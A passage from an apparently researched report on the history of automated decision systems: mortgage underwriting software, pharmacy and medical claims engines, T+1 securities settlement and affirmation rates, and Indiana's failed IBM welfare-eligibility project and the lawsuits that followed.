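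| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |
| Accept | Caution | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |

The second and fourth rows matter most because they cover the loans on which the software and the underwriters disagreed. Borrowers whom only the 1995 software accepted fell behind at a fifth of the average rate, the same as those whom both accepted. Borrowers whom only the underwriters accepted fell behind slightly more often than those whom neither accepted. Overall, the half of the loans that the underwriters accepted had a slightly higher late-payment rate (1.04) than the half they didn't (0.96).

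Freddie Mac was judging its own product. Gates and Zorn worked for the company, which owned the loans and the software and had promised a skeptical senator in writing that automated underwriting would be good for borrowers. The sample was also small and came from one lender's affordable-housing program. Every loan in it had already been approved once, so it included no applicants whom the lender's staff had initially rejected. If those underwriters had screened out the obvious bad risks, the reviewers had only the hard cases left to sort. The 2000 version of the software had a further advantage if Freddie Mac used the history of these loans to build it.

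Even so, the gap in the 1995 results is too wide to dismiss. The software rated the same hard cases as the reviewers and separated them well by risk. It seems safe to conclude that it predicted default better than these underwriters did on these loans, but not that it would outperform every underwriter.

The 2000 version also let through more risk than the 1995 version. It accepted 87 percent of the loans, up from 45 percent. Gates, Perry and Zorn attributed the rising acceptance rates to greater accuracy and growing confidence in the tool. But the loans that the 2000 version accepted had a late-payment rate of 0.70, more than three times that of the smaller group the 1995 version accepted. Better prediction allowed lending to more people at a given level of risk, and Freddie Mac evidently chose to take on more risk as well.

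### Who got the loans

The main beneficiaries were people whose payments would take a large share of their income. Manual guidelines typically limited total debt payments to about 36 percent of income. Loan Prospector accepted some applicants at up to 72 percent, at first usually because they had good credit scores, large down payments or savings. Freddie Mac's staff publicized the case of a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and got a mortgage with payments that would take nearly 45 percent of her income.

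This was less reckless than it sounds, because people usually default when they lose income and can't sell the house for enough to repay the loan. A borrower who loses her job can't make the payments, even if they were comfortable before. A Federal Reserve study in 1996 found that the initial ratio of payments to income was at best weakly related to default once other factors were taken into account.

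Critics worried that the programs would perpetuate old inequalities, since they learned from past lending and relied on credit records that poorer people often lacked. Gates and colleagues answered by running applications from 2002 through successive versions of Loan Prospector. The 1995 version would have accepted about 52 percent of low- and moderate-income households, and the 2002 version accepted 83 percent. But in *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores and Judgmental Review* (2002), Collins, Harvey and Nigro found that strict use of one bank's own scoring model led to more denials for such borrowers than either a simple judgmental system or credit bureau scores. The two findings are compatible, because whether automation helped poorer applicants depended on which factors a model included and where the lender set the cutoff.

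A shared program also spread any change in lending rules to many lenders at once. Thousands of loan officers with different habits could not have loosened their standards together in this way. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared early adopters of Loan Prospector with early users of Desktop Underwriter, which still applied the old rules, to separate the effect of the new rules from that of automation in general. Loan Prospector increased lending at high multiples of income by about 10 percent. Where its early users' market share was one standard deviation higher, house prices rose an extra 1.8 percent over three years. Prices in different places also moved more closely together when lenders there used the same systems. Foote and colleagues, however, doubt that the technology caused the housing boom of the 2000s, which they attribute to optimism about house prices.

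### Drug claims at the counter

Insurers automated prescription claims before most other kinds of claims. Pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for employers and insurers, began as claims processors in the late 1960s. They had to handle a very large number of small bills, according to the National Health Policy Forum's *The ABCs of PBMs*. PCS, the market leader, paid 75.8 million claims worth $1.2 billion in the year to March 1988, or about $16 each. For claims that small, even a few minutes of a clerk's time was a significant part of the cost.

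PCS was then connecting pharmacies to a system that confirmed the customer's coverage before accepting the claim electronically. Citeline's *PCS RECAP ON-LINE RxDRUG CLAIMS PROCESSING SYSTEM*, a trade report from the time, says the system had reached 7,500 of the company's 61,000 pharmacies and was handling more than a million claims a month.

In the system that developed, a pharmacy employee enters the patient's insurance, the drug and the prescriber, and the claim travels through an electronic exchange to the benefit manager. The benefit manager's computer checks that the patient is covered that day and that the plan pays for the drug, calculates the price and the patient's share, and replies within seconds. Texas's Medicaid system, for example, runs more than 100 checks on each drug claim, according to Texas HHSC's *Pharmacy Claims System*.

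To check whether a refill is too early, the computer needs only the date, the quantity and the daily dose. Suppose a patient buys 30 tablets to take once a day, and the plan will not pay for more until three-quarters of them should be gone. If she returns after 20 days, the computer rejects the claim because 22.5 days have not passed. If she has a good reason, such as a long trip, she can tell the pharmacist, who can call the insurer or the doctor.

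States differed in how much of this they left to computers. GAO's *Prescription Drugs and Medicaid* (1996) covered systems in five states that screened prescriptions for Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Three states denied early refills automatically, and the other two left the decision to the pharmacist. Over a year the five systems screened 31.7 million claims and sent warnings about 6.3 million of them, for problems such as early refills or drugs that interact badly. Only about 650,000 of those prescriptions, about a tenth, were canceled. Pharmacists filled the rest after using their judgment or talking to the patient or doctor.

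About $25 million of the roughly $30 million that the five states saved came from the simplest check, which refused claims for people who were not eligible on the day. GAO used figures from the states and their contractors without verifying them.

### Why drug claims came first

The drug business had already done much of the necessary standardization. In the 1970s pharmacies had to fill in a different paper form for each insurer, but in 1980 the National Council for Prescription Drug Programs (NCPDP), the industry's standards body, issued a universal form. NCPDP's *Basic Guide to Standards* (2006) dates real-time decisions to 1988, a year later than the National Health Policy Forum does, and a common electronic format to 1989. So the first real-time systems each had their own message format, but pharmacists had been sending roughly the same information on paper for years.

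Words and numbers also had to mean the same thing to everyone. If one pharmacy bills a 5-milliliter bottle of eye drops as a quantity of 1 and another bills it as 5, a computer that multiplies quantity by price will get one of them wrong by a factor of five. NCPDP therefore allowed only three billing units for all drugs: each, milliliter and gram. A tablet and a skin patch both count as "each."

Records of who was covered also had to be current. New York's Medicaid program used to mail paper cards every month, so a person who left the program the day after the mailing could use the card for weeks. In 1986 the state introduced a central system that doctors and pharmacies could query at any hour. The state estimated that ending coverage on the exact day a person left saved more than $10 million a year.

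Other states were slower. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Point-of-Service Claims Management Systems for Medicaid* reports that in June 1991 only six had definite plans for deciding claims in real time. It lists money, staff and the lack of uniform electronic formats among the obstacles. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), the federal government later made NCPDP's format the national standard for drug claims and set a separate one for doctors and hospitals.

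### Inside a medical claims engine

A medical claim is harder to decide than a drug claim because it may list several services, each with its own codes, and the right decision can depend on a diagnosis or on what other doctors did. Medicare's process, described earlier, follows the rules of one national program, while a private insurer's engine also has to track thousands of employers' benefit plans and the prices the insurer has negotiated with each doctor and hospital.

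Once the electronic claim has passed front-end checks like Medicare's, the engine looks up the patient in the membership records and confirms that the coverage was in force on the date of treatment. A claim for a newborn can stop here if the parents have not yet enrolled the baby. The engine also has to find the doctor's record, and the right contract if the doctor works at more than one practice.

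The computer next checks the claim against the benefit rules. The patient's plan may exclude the service, limit the number of visits a year or require advance approval, and another insurer may have to pay first. The claim then goes through coding edits like Medicare's.

If the claim passes all these checks, the engine calculates the payment. Suppose a doctor charges $300 for a visit but has agreed with the insurer to accept $180. The patient has to pay $100 before her insurance starts paying, and 20 percent of the cost after that. She owes $100 plus 20 percent of the remaining $80, or $116, and the insurer pays $64. The engine also has to record that she has met the $100 requirement, or it will charge her that amount again for the next visit.

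At the end the engine pays the claim, denies it or holds it for an employee. It usually holds a claim because two records conflict or someone needs to read something. Insurers could reduce holds by cleaning up their membership lists and contracts, but they could also program the engine to deny the doubtful claims. Automatic denials of medical care became a serious public dispute only later.

Doctors' claims also differ from pharmacy claims in their timing. A pharmacist learns of a rejection before handing over the drug and can often correct the claim on the spot, but a doctor files the claim after treating the patient. In late 2005 insurers received 29 percent of claims more than a month after treatment, so the patient might have forgotten the visit by the time anyone noticed a wrong denial.

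### How much the insurers automated

In surveys by America's Health Insurance Plans, the insurers' trade association, members reported adjudicating 37 percent of claims automatically in 2002, 75 percent in 2009 and 79 percent in 2011, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. An automatic decision cost 99 cents, while a delayed claim, which often needed manual work, cost $3.99.

Electronic filing rose first. *More doctors file electronically, industry says* (Chin, 2006) reported that the share of claims arriving electronically had risen from 44 to 75 percent in four years. The survey behind the report covered nearly 25 million claims that 26 insurers processed in one week in late 2005. The insurers said they processed 98 percent of claims within 30 days, but California Healthline's *Most Insurance Claims Filed Electronically* reported that this figure covered only claims they had accepted.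 They had sent back one in seven as incomplete or incorrect, and the survey did not count denials.

The American Medical Association's findings were less favorable to insurers. Health Data Management's *AMA* reports that the association examined 2.4 million electronic claims from early 2011 and found an average error rate of 19.3 percent at large commercial insurers, slightly higher than the year before, although several of them paid faster. The association represents doctors, who want higher payments, while the other surveys came from the companies that make those payments. An insurer can easily have high rates of both automatic decisions and errors, because an engine with an outdated price list will misprice every claim that uses the list without holding any for review.

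Material that a person has to read was the hardest to standardize. By 2015 doctors and hospitals were sending 94 percent of their claims to insurers electronically, according to CAQH (2016), a health industry group that tracks these transactions. They sent 6 percent of claim attachments, such as medical records, the same way, and the rest by fax, mail or email.

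## Straight-through processing and the move to next-day settlement, 1990–2026

Brokers had cleared the paper backlog by the 1980s, but a US share trade still took five business days to settle. The wait fell to three days in 1995. In the early 2000s the industry tried to cut it to one day but gave up, largely because investment managers had little to gain from paying for new systems. The wait fell to two days in 2017 and to one on May 28, 2024. By 2026 computers handled most of the steps between a trade and its settlement, but the share of trades that failed to settle on time was about the same as before the 2024 change.

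### From five days to three

Until a trade settles, either side can go bankrupt and leave the other to find another buyer or seller at the current price. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2004), gave the crash of October 1987 as an example. Ten of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost at least 35 percent of their value over five days, the time a trade then took to settle. If a buyer who had agreed to pay $50 a share defaulted, the seller might have had to accept $32.50.

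In 1989 the Group of Thirty, a body of senior financiers, urged every market to settle within three days by 1992 and named same-day settlement as the final goal. An American task force reached a similar conclusion in 1992 and summed up its reasoning as "time equals risk." The SEC adopted a three-day rule in 1993, which took effect on June 7, 1995.

Firms now had two fewer days to find and correct mistakes, but settlement fails did not increase. In May 1995, the last full month under the old cycle, 8.43 percent of deliveries through the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) failed. In November the figure was 7.67 percent, although trading was 14 percent heavier, and in the first seven months of 2003 it averaged 6.80 percent. The shorter cycle cannot be credited with the whole decline, because the industry improved several other parts of the process at about the same time.

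### An institutional trade step by step

When two brokers trade on an exchange, the exchange's computer already has both sides of the deal and can send the clearing house a single agreed record. By 2004 about 99.9 percent of share trades between brokers arrived this way, according to the Securities Industry Association (2004), the brokers' trade group. The other half of the transaction, between the broker and a large customer such as a pension fund, was harder because the customer's investment manager, the broker and the custodian bank that holds the customer's securities all keep their own records.

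Suppose a manager wants 100,000 shares of one company for three mutual funds. The trade then goes through six steps:

1. The broker buys all 100,000 shares as a block trade and sends the manager a notice with the quantity and price.
2. The manager sends an allocation, which divides the block among the funds: 50,000 shares for fund A, 30,000 for B and 20,000 for C.
3. The broker replies with a confirmation for each fund, listing the shares, price, commission, fees and settlement date.
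4. The manager, or a computer at a central matching service, compares each confirmation with the manager's own record.
5. If they agree, the manager or the custodian affirms the trade. Affirmation is the customer's formal agreement to the details. A matching service can also generate it automatically.
6. The affirmed trade goes to the depository as a settlement instruction. Once the delivering firm authorizes it, the depository moves the shares and the money between accounts.

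Matching can catch a broker who confirms 3,000 shares for fund B instead of 30,000. It helps much less when the manager's own staff mistakenly allocate fund B's shares to fund C. The broker prepares its confirmations from the allocation, so both records would contain the same error and would match.

In the early 2000s most firms did these steps one after another. Each side waited for the other's message, added some information and sent it back, and many employees retyped the same details into several systems. In the first half of 2003, brokers confirmed about 86 percent of institutional trades on the day of the trade, but customers affirmed only about 23 percent that day. Customers had affirmed 85 percent by the next day and 88.5 percent by two days after the trade. They never affirmed the other 11 percent or so through the central service, and brokers generally had to enter delivery orders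 for those trades by hand.

Firms sent back about 6.7 percent of unaffirmed trades after delivery, which the Securities Industry Association calculated was 37 times the rate for affirmed trades. Some of that difference probably reflects the trades themselves, since complicated or disputed trades are harder to affirm. Most customers could affirm a day late and still settle on time under a three-day cycle, but not under next-day settlement.

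### The first attempt

The Securities Industry Association set up a committee in 1999 to study next-day settlement, or T+1. Its plan relied on straight-through processing of trades from execution to settlement. In a business case published in 2000, the association estimated that T+1 would cost the industry $8 billion and save it $2.7 billion a year, recovering the cost in about three years. It also estimated that T+1 would reduce the value of trades awaiting settlement by $250 billion, or 67 percent.

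Critics thought the project would cost more and take longer to pay off. An association of investment advisers complained that the study had miscounted the firms affected and underestimated what small and mid-sized managers would have to spend.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Securities Industry Association moved its target for next-day settlement (T+1) from June 2004 to June 2005, according to Finextra's *SIA delays securities industry move to T+1*. On July 18, 2002, its board voted unanimously to drop the target. The chairman said the industry needed better straight-through processing before it could properly evaluate T+1, according to Langton (2002), in *U.S securities industry places T+1 on hold*. The board planned to revisit the settlement period in 2004.

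In 2004, the association still opposed a shorter cycle. It told the SEC that the reduction in risk looked fairly modest for the cost, and that firms would have less time to correct errors. Firms had also been busy with other projects, including the switch to decimal share prices, disaster planning and new duties under the Patriot Act. The association believed that straight-through processing would provide most of the benefits even if settlement still took three days.

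Foreign investors had a separate problem because most currency trades settle in two days. A fund in Tokyo that bought US shares might owe dollars before its currency trade had delivered them. A July 2002 white paper, described by the New York Fed, concluded that investors abroad, particularly in Asia, would have difficulty paying for their shares in time.

Better systems were also hard to fund because the costs and benefits fell on different firms. Investment managers would have to buy software to send allocations earlier and affirm trades the same day, but the association acknowledged that brokers would get most of the benefit. Brokers could not easily press managers to buy it, because a manager that objected could take its business to a competitor.

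The same problem contributed to the failure of the Global Straight Through Processing Association (GSTPA), a consortium of banks, brokers and managers that tried to build a worldwide matching service. *The death of the GSTPA* (Pratt, 2020) describes how the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), the parent of the US depository and clearing house, left the project in 2000 and formed a rival with the information company Thomson. Some of the banks represented on DTCC's board were also backing the consortium. The consortium's system went live in September 2002, two months after the industry had dropped its plan to move to T+1, which had been one of the main reasons to buy the product. Its chief executive said the consortium had made a fine product that nobody wanted to buy. The owners had spent $100 million by the time they voted to dissolve the consortium at the end of the year.

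The SEC later wrote that the T+1 work was postponed because recovering from the 2001 attacks took priority. That explains the first year's delay better than the next two decades. The technology for same-day matching existed by 2002, but most customers had neither a commercial reason nor a legal duty to use it. In 2004 the SEC asked for comments on a rule requiring same-day affirmation, and the association told the SEC that year that it would not happen without a rule. The SEC did not adopt one until 2023.

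### Two days, then one

DTCC commissioned a new study from the Boston Consulting Group in 2012. The study found that the industry could reach T+2 mainly by doing the existing steps faster and changing some rules. T+1 would have required systems that processed trades almost in real time, along with changes to securities lending and to the way foreign buyers paid. In 2015, an SEC advisory committee that represents investors recommended going directly to T+1, but the SEC chose the cheaper option and moved the market to T+2 in September 2017.

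Sharp swings in share prices in 2020 and 2021 revived interest in a shorter settlement cycle. DTCC and the trade associations for brokers and investment funds began working on T+1 in 2021. The SEC proposed a rule in February 2022. According to SEC (2022), the industry had by then completed many of the preparations listed in the 2000 business case. The SEC adopted the final rule a year later and set May 28, 2024 as the date for the move to T+1.

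The industry started from a better position than in 2002. A central matching service had been running for two decades, and the move to T+2 had already shortened settlement by a day. This time there was also a legal deadline, and a rule that directly addressed affirmation.

The deadline seems to have made a difference. At the end of January 2024, customers were affirming 73 percent of trades in time, according to SIFMA (2024), the successor to the Securities Industry Association. In May, the month of the change, the figure was 88 percent, and by September the industry was reporting nearly 95 percent. The software had been available for years, so it can't alone explain such a rapid improvement. Firms had to install it, change their working hours or press their slower partners, and now they had a reason to do so by a particular date.

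### What the rules require

The basic rule, 15c6-1, prohibits brokers from making contracts to buy or sell most securities with settlement later than the next business day, unless both sides expressly agree to a different date when they trade. Government and municipal bonds are among the exceptions.

Rule 15c6-2 covers the steps before settlement. A broker must either sign an agreement with the other parties or have written procedures designed to finish the allocation, confirmation and affirmation of each trade on the day it is made, as early as technology allows. A broker that relies on procedures must set target times, describe how it investigates discrepancies and deals with parties who are late, and measure how many trades it completes on time. Investment advisers registered with the SEC must keep records of these steps, with a time stamp on every allocation and affirmation.

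The rule places most of the responsibility on brokers, although the customer or its custodian usually affirms the trade. It does not set a minimum affirmation rate or require anyone to use a matching service. In 2004 the SEC worried that such a requirement would burden small firms and lock the industry into one technology. A manager can still affirm trades by hand if it does so quickly enough.

Rule 17Ad-27 requires matching services to have policies designed to promote straight-through processing. They must also publish an annual report with monthly figures on how many trades they handled, how many of those trades customers affirmed on the trade date, and how much of the work was manual. SEC (2023) considered requiring particular results but chose to require policies and disclosure instead.

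### Who still affirms by hand

Detailed figures are available because of the disclosure rule. DTCC's *Central Matching Service Provider (“CMSP”) Annual Report* for 2025 covers two connected systems. CTM compares allocations with confirmations, and TradeSuite ID handles affirmation. The table shows the share of confirmations that customers or software affirmed by the depository's cutoff of 9 p.m. on the trade date.

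| Route to affirmation | Affirmed by 9 p.m., 2025 average |
|---|---|
| Automatic, as soon as CTM finds a match | 99.55% |
| Prime brokers | 98.65% |
| Automatic, after comparing the allocation with a separate broker confirmation | 96.41% |
| All bilateral trades | About 91% |
| Affirmed outside the automatic routes | About 89% |
| All trades | Nearly 96% |

Prime brokers, which hold securities and settle trades for hedge funds and similar clients, account for about 60 percent of the volume. Bilateral trades, including the automatic ones, make up the rest, so the rows overlap. Their rate varied between 88 and 93 percent over the year.

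The 99.55 percent figure is impressive but a little circular. The software affirms those trades because it has already found that the two sides agree, and any disagreement would have shown up at that matching stage. Firms that chose the automatic route may also have had cleaner records to begin with. DTCC's "manual" category includes everything that did not go through the company's own automatic routes, so it could include trades that a custodian affirmed with its own software.

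Employees now type in very few trade records. In 2025, they entered by hand less than 0.02 percent of allocations and less than 0.15 percent of confirmations in CTM, and less than 1 percent of confirmations in TradeSuite ID. Most of the remaining manual work is therefore checking, correcting and affirming records that arrived electronically.

DTCC's *Equities by the Numbers* (2026) shows where the delays were in April 2026. Trades that only a custodian could affirm made up 10 percent of the volume, and custodians had affirmed 80 percent of them by the 9 p.m. cutoff. Trades that either the custodian or the manager could affirm made up another 19 percent, and 87 percent of them met the cutoff. Together these two groups accounted for roughly three-quarters of the late or missing affirmations. But the custodian-only rate rose to 91 percent by midnight, so many of those trades were late but not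 disputed. DTCC says the slower bilateral trades involve more custodians and managers outside the United States, some of whom would be affirming in the middle of the night.

DTCC deliberately keeps some manual steps, because certain clients need them or because it judges that automating them would cost more than it is worth. A manager that trades a few times a week may find it cheaper to use a screen than to connect its computers to CTM. Before the 2024 deadline, DTCC offered such managers a reduced-price automation package, but hardly any took it. DTCC has since renamed the package and added features, and now lets small clients upload many trades at once.

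DTCC also considered replacing affirmation. The United States is the only market with a separate confirmation and affirmation process. In 2025 the company proposed a system in which the parties would match their settlement details and authorize delivery earlier, which would have removed some duplicate checks. Clients liked the idea in principle, and custodians were more interested than others, but affirmation rates were already high, firms had other priorities and no regulator required the change. The consortium had met much the same obstacle in 2002, after building its product. DTCC dropped its proposal before building the system and decided to rebuild the existing process on newer computers by the end of 2029.

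The existing systems coped well with heavy trading. On April 7, 2025, during market turbulence, TradeSuite ID processed more than 5.8 million transactions, against a 2024 daily average of 2.5 million. CTM handled 3.7 million, nearly twice its average. DTCC reported no disruption at either system, whereas a much smaller surge in 1968 had forced the markets to close on Wednesdays.

### More affirmations, but no fewer fails

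If late or missing affirmations were a major cause of settlement fails, fails should have dropped as affirmation improved. DTCC's figures show no such drop:

| | May 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed by 9 p.m. on the trade date | 88.39% | 94.80% |
| Fail rate at NSCC, the clearing house | 2.00% | 2.14% |
| Fail rate at DTC, the depository | 2.83% | 3.01% |

The share of trades that missed the affirmation cutoff fell by more than half, from 11.61 to 5.20 percent. Both fail rates rose slightly.

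One interpretation is that automation did not reduce fails because it did not address their main causes. Both sides of an affirmed trade have accepted its details, but the seller may still not have the shares. It may have lent them out and not received them back, or it may be waiting for shares from another trade that failed. This matters especially at NSCC, which nets each firm's trades and then checks whether a firm that owes shares has them in its depository account. Matching trade details does not supply missing shares. Affirmation should do more to prevent fails caused by a wrong quantity or account number, but these could be too few to affect the overall rate much.

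The other interpretation is that automation prevented an increase in fails. Firms had one business day instead of two to find missing shares, correct account details and call each other about discrepancies, so holding the fail rate at about 2 percent could be a considerable success. The SEC had warned in 2004 that a shorter cycle could produce more fails if the industry was not ready, and the brokers' association had made a similar point.

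The small increases are weak evidence of a change, because they come from two individual months and the rates vary. SIFMA reported a depository rate of 3.31 percent for July 2024, which was higher than in either month in the table, and described it as consistent with the rates under T+2. Next-day settlement does not seem to have caused a lasting rise in fails. It is harder to tell whether automation prevented one, because the whole US market changed on the same day, leaving no comparison group. DTCC's annual report breaks down affirmation by workflow, but not fails. Comparing fail rates for similar trades with and without automatic affirmation would help answer the question.

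Regulators wanted T+1 mainly to reduce the number of unsettled trades outstanding at any moment, rather than to reduce fails. The change clearly shrank the fund that NSCC's members contribute to, which protects the clearing house if one of them defaults. The fund averaged $12.8 billion in the three months before the change and $9.8 billion afterwards, which freed about $3 billion for other uses.

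SIFMA and its partners have warned that same-day settlement could introduce significant risks, and they do not see it as the natural next step. Firms' current habits support the warning. Straight-through processing removed most of the typing from block trades, but firms still tend to send them in a rush at the end of the day. In 2025 about 72 percent of the block trades sent to CTM on the trade date arrived between 4 and 7 p.m., after the stock market had closed. Same-day settlement would require firms to do this work while the market was open, or the depository and the payment systems to stay open much later.

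### Europe prepares for 2027

The European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland plan to move from T+2 to T+1 together on October 11, 2027. Their firms can learn from the American experience, but they can't simply copy the process because they don't use affirmation. They also settle trades in many different depositories, whereas most US shares settle in one. A broker in London and a manager in Paris could agree on the shares, the price and the date but still send their instructions to different depositories.

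DTCC has therefore told CTM users to name the place of settlement on every trade. The system began issuing warnings about missing entries on December 6, 2025, and DTCC planned to reject incomplete trades from September 2026. At the end of 2025, only 55 percent of clients filled in the field on every allocation. By April 2026, however, the field was complete on 97.77 percent of trades in DTCC's Europe, Middle East and Africa region, which suggests that the clients who left gaps did so on a small share of their trades.

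In the same month, firms in that region matched 97.27 percent of their trades on the trade date, only about a percentage point behind the Americas. They were further behind on standing settlement instructions, the stored account details each side uses to send shares and cash. DTCC's database supplied these automatically for 82 percent of managers' allocations, compared with 91 percent in the Americas. The European figures may also overstate the region's automation, because they cover only firms that already use DTCC's matching platform, which probably excludes those with the most manual work left to automate.

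## Welfare eligibility in Colorado, Texas and Indiana, 2004–2010

Welfare offices had to collect pay slips, bank statements and utility bills on paper from applicants, whereas brokers and insurers mostly automated decisions about records that other businesses had sent them. In the 2000s several US states tried to move this work from local offices to software, scanning centers and call centers. The best evidence of the effects comes from Indiana, where IBM ran the project under a $1.3 billion contract. A year after counties switched to the new system, about 15 percent fewer people were getting food stamps than would be expected from the trend in other counties.

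Indiana still made the final determinations, so it had not fully delegated its decisions. But a single employee was no longer responsible for each family's case. A missing document often led to a denial, when a caseworker might have resolved the problem with a phone call.

### What caseworkers did

The projects covered three main programs for people with low incomes: Medicaid, food stamps (now called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP) and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash to families with children. The eligibility rules are partly arithmetic. For example, a household usually qualifies for SNAP if its income is below 130 percent of the federal poverty line before deductions and below 100 percent after deductions. A computer can easily apply such a rule once somebody has established who lives in the household and what they earn.

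Caseworkers spent much of their time establishing the facts that determined eligibility. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes the process in Indiana. Applicants listed everyone in the household and every source of income, supplied supporting documents and usually had an interview. Recipients had to prove their eligibility again every six months for TANF, every six to 12 months for SNAP and every 12 months for Medicaid.

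Each caseworker had a group of families and guided them through all this. The caseworker interviewed the families, recorded changes, answered questions and typically had each family's paper file at hand, according to Bailey's (2010) opinion for the state appeals court in *Sheila Perdue, et al. vs. Anne W. Murphy*. If this year's application lacked a birth certificate, last year's copy might be in the file.

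State officials thought these personal relationships also invited fraud. In one case, a caseworker had colluded with members of an Indianapolis church to take $62,000 in food stamps and cash assistance. Governor Mitch Daniels called Indiana's welfare system "America's worst," although its SNAP error rates in 2007 were only slightly above the national average and below those of Ohio and Michigan. He and other officials expected a central system to cut costs and fraud, and to let people apply without visiting an office.

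### Colorado and Texas

Colorado introduced a statewide benefits computer system in 2004. County staff kept their jobs, but the software applied the rules. The legal scholar Danielle Citron later described hundreds of rules that its programmers had mistranslated. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in the law. Colorado kept the system and had to correct the rules.

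Texas went further in replacing local offices. In 2005 it hired the consulting firm Accenture to build a system that would computerize eligibility decisions for the state's Children's Health Insurance Program. Texas canceled the contract in 2007 after a rollout in two counties wrongly ended thousands of cases, according to Wu and Meyer. Indiana's officials had based their own plan on the Texas model of "remote eligibility" and had already signed with IBM in December 2006.

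### From application to denial in Indiana

In March 2007 about 70 percent of the Indiana welfare agency's employees moved to Affiliated Computer Services, one of IBM's partners. Twelve mostly rural counties switched to the new way of working in October 2007, followed by 27 in March 2008 and 20 that May, bringing the total to 59 of the state's 92 counties.

An applicant in one of these counties applied online or by phone. The agency's computer scheduled an interview, usually by telephone, and sent a notice of the time. After the interview, the applicant received a form with checked boxes showing what kinds of documents to send, such as proof of rent or income. Employees at a document center scanned the documents and used printed barcodes, case numbers or Social Security numbers to attach them to an electronic file. The remaining work went into a computerized queue as separate tasks. Applicants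 who called with a question got a different operator each time.

The agency could not match about 1.2 percent of the documents it received to a case. The American Civil Liberties Union, which sued the state, said applicants had to submit as many as 20 to 30 documents and that one missing document was enough for a rejection. If each of 20 documents independently had a 1.2 percent chance of not being matched, about one applicant in five would have at least one unmatched document. The real share was probably lower, because papers sent together tend to get lost together and many applicants had fewer to send.

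The backlog of unprocessed documents also grew, from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009, according to Wu and Meyer, who cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*. The system accepted only scanned documents, so clients had to resubmit what the local office already had on paper.

If the agency had no record of a document by the deadline, it gave the case a three-digit code and sent a standard letter. Code 309 was "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility," and code 315 was "failure to cooperate in verifying income." The letter didn't identify the missing document. Applicants could get the same letter whether they had never sent the document or the agency had lost it, forgotten to ask for it properly, asked for something it had no right to or rejected a valid substitute.

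Missed interviews caused denials too. One woman was in the hospital with terminal cancer at the time of her interview. She called to explain but lost her benefits anyway, according to Indiana's later lawsuit against IBM.

Some wrong denials came from call center workers who had fallen behind. They sometimes recommended denying an application early to make their work look timely, and told the applicant to reapply or appeal. The contract gave IBM more reason to worry about delay than about mistakes. IBM paid damages for missing some deadlines during the rollout, but the separate penalties for inaccurate processing were to start only after every county had switched, which never happened.

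### The courts and "failure to cooperate"

The ACLU filed a class action on March 26, 2008, two days after the second group of counties switched. The deciding question was whether the denial letters gave people enough information to defend themselves. The trial judge agreed with the state that they did when read together with the earlier form, which listed the documents each applicant had to send.

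In *Perdue v. Gargano*, the Indiana Supreme Court unanimously held that the state's denial letters violated the constitutional right to due process because they did not give the individual facts behind each denial (Dickson, 2012). A form sent before the decision could not make up for this, since at best it let people guess why the agency had later turned them down. Without the facts, people could not tell whether the agency was wrong, and many would assume that it was right.

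Federal law bars a household from food stamps if it "refuses to cooperate," and the lower courts had concluded that merely failing to send a document did not count as refusing. The Supreme Court instead read the regulations to allow the state to deny an application when the household had not completed the process, provided the agency had given the required help.

Sheila Perdue, the named plaintiff, had severe hearing loss. She could not follow her telephone interview and asked for one in person, but the interviewer refused. She took her papers to a help center, but nobody there would help her with the forms. She filled them in as best she could and lost her food stamps and Medicaid. The court ruled that the state had to accommodate her disability, though not necessarily by giving her a caseworker.

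### The state and IBM blame each other

The project stopped expanding after the third group of counties. In March 2009 the agency sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including long waits, wrongly categorized documents, high staff turnover and late decisions. IBM denied that the contract required a formal plan to correct them but agreed to one that July. Soon afterwards, federal Medicaid officials wrote to the state about complaints of unanswered applications, wrongly ended coverage and denial notices that did not explain how to appeal. In October the state gave notice that it was ending the contract. It adopted a "hybrid" system that returned eligibility decisions to local offices and brought back more face-to-face contact.

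Indiana and IBM sued each other on May 13, 2010. The state asked for more than $170 million and IBM for more than $52 million. David's (2016) opinion in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* sets out both sides' accounts.

IBM could reasonably argue that circumstances had changed. Indiana's unemployment rate more than doubled during the recession, floods hit the state in 2008, and the state expanded IBM's work 11 times. One addition, a new health insurance plan, drew far more applications than the state had forecast. The head of the welfare division had also given IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in October 2008, and in December Daniels called the new system "far better than what preceded it."

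The state answered that IBM had agreed to deadlines and kept missing them. The contract let IBM ask for changes in a recession or give notice of a natural disaster, and IBM had done neither. IBM executives admitted at trial that the state had reason to be dissatisfied in 2009.

In 2012 the trial judge, David Dreyer, blamed the dispute on "misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition," as quoted in Government Technology's *Nobody Wins in Indiana vs. IBM Lawsuit, Judge Says*. But he found that the state had benefited from the project and that IBM's failures were not serious enough to justify ending the contract for cause. He awarded IBM about $52 million, including $40 million for subcontractors that the state had kept on, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *State, IBM contest $62 million award for canceled welfare contract*.

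An appeals court reversed the main finding in 2014, and the Indiana Supreme Court agreed in 2016 that IBM had materially breached the contract. The following year a different trial judge awarded the state $128 million in damages, minus about $50 million it owed IBM. IBM still disagreed, and one of the state's lawyers told Fortune (2017) that the company had "refused all along to take responsibility."

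The Indiana Supreme Court upheld $125 million in direct damages in 2019. The award rested on the premise that the hybrid system was essentially the same as the one IBM had promised, only more expensive. Justice Slaughter disagreed with part of the ruling over that premise, according to Case Clips (2019), the state courts' digest of opinions. His objection was reasonable, since the hybrid brought back much of the face-to-face work the original plan was meant to eliminate.

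### How many people lost benefits

The recession and the quality of the old system both make the new one hard to judge. More people need food stamps in a recession, so enrollment could rise even while a bad system was turning eligible people away. Wu and Meyer got around this by comparing the 59 counties that switched before the rollout was halted with 31 that never did. They left out the two largest counties, which were too different from the rest.

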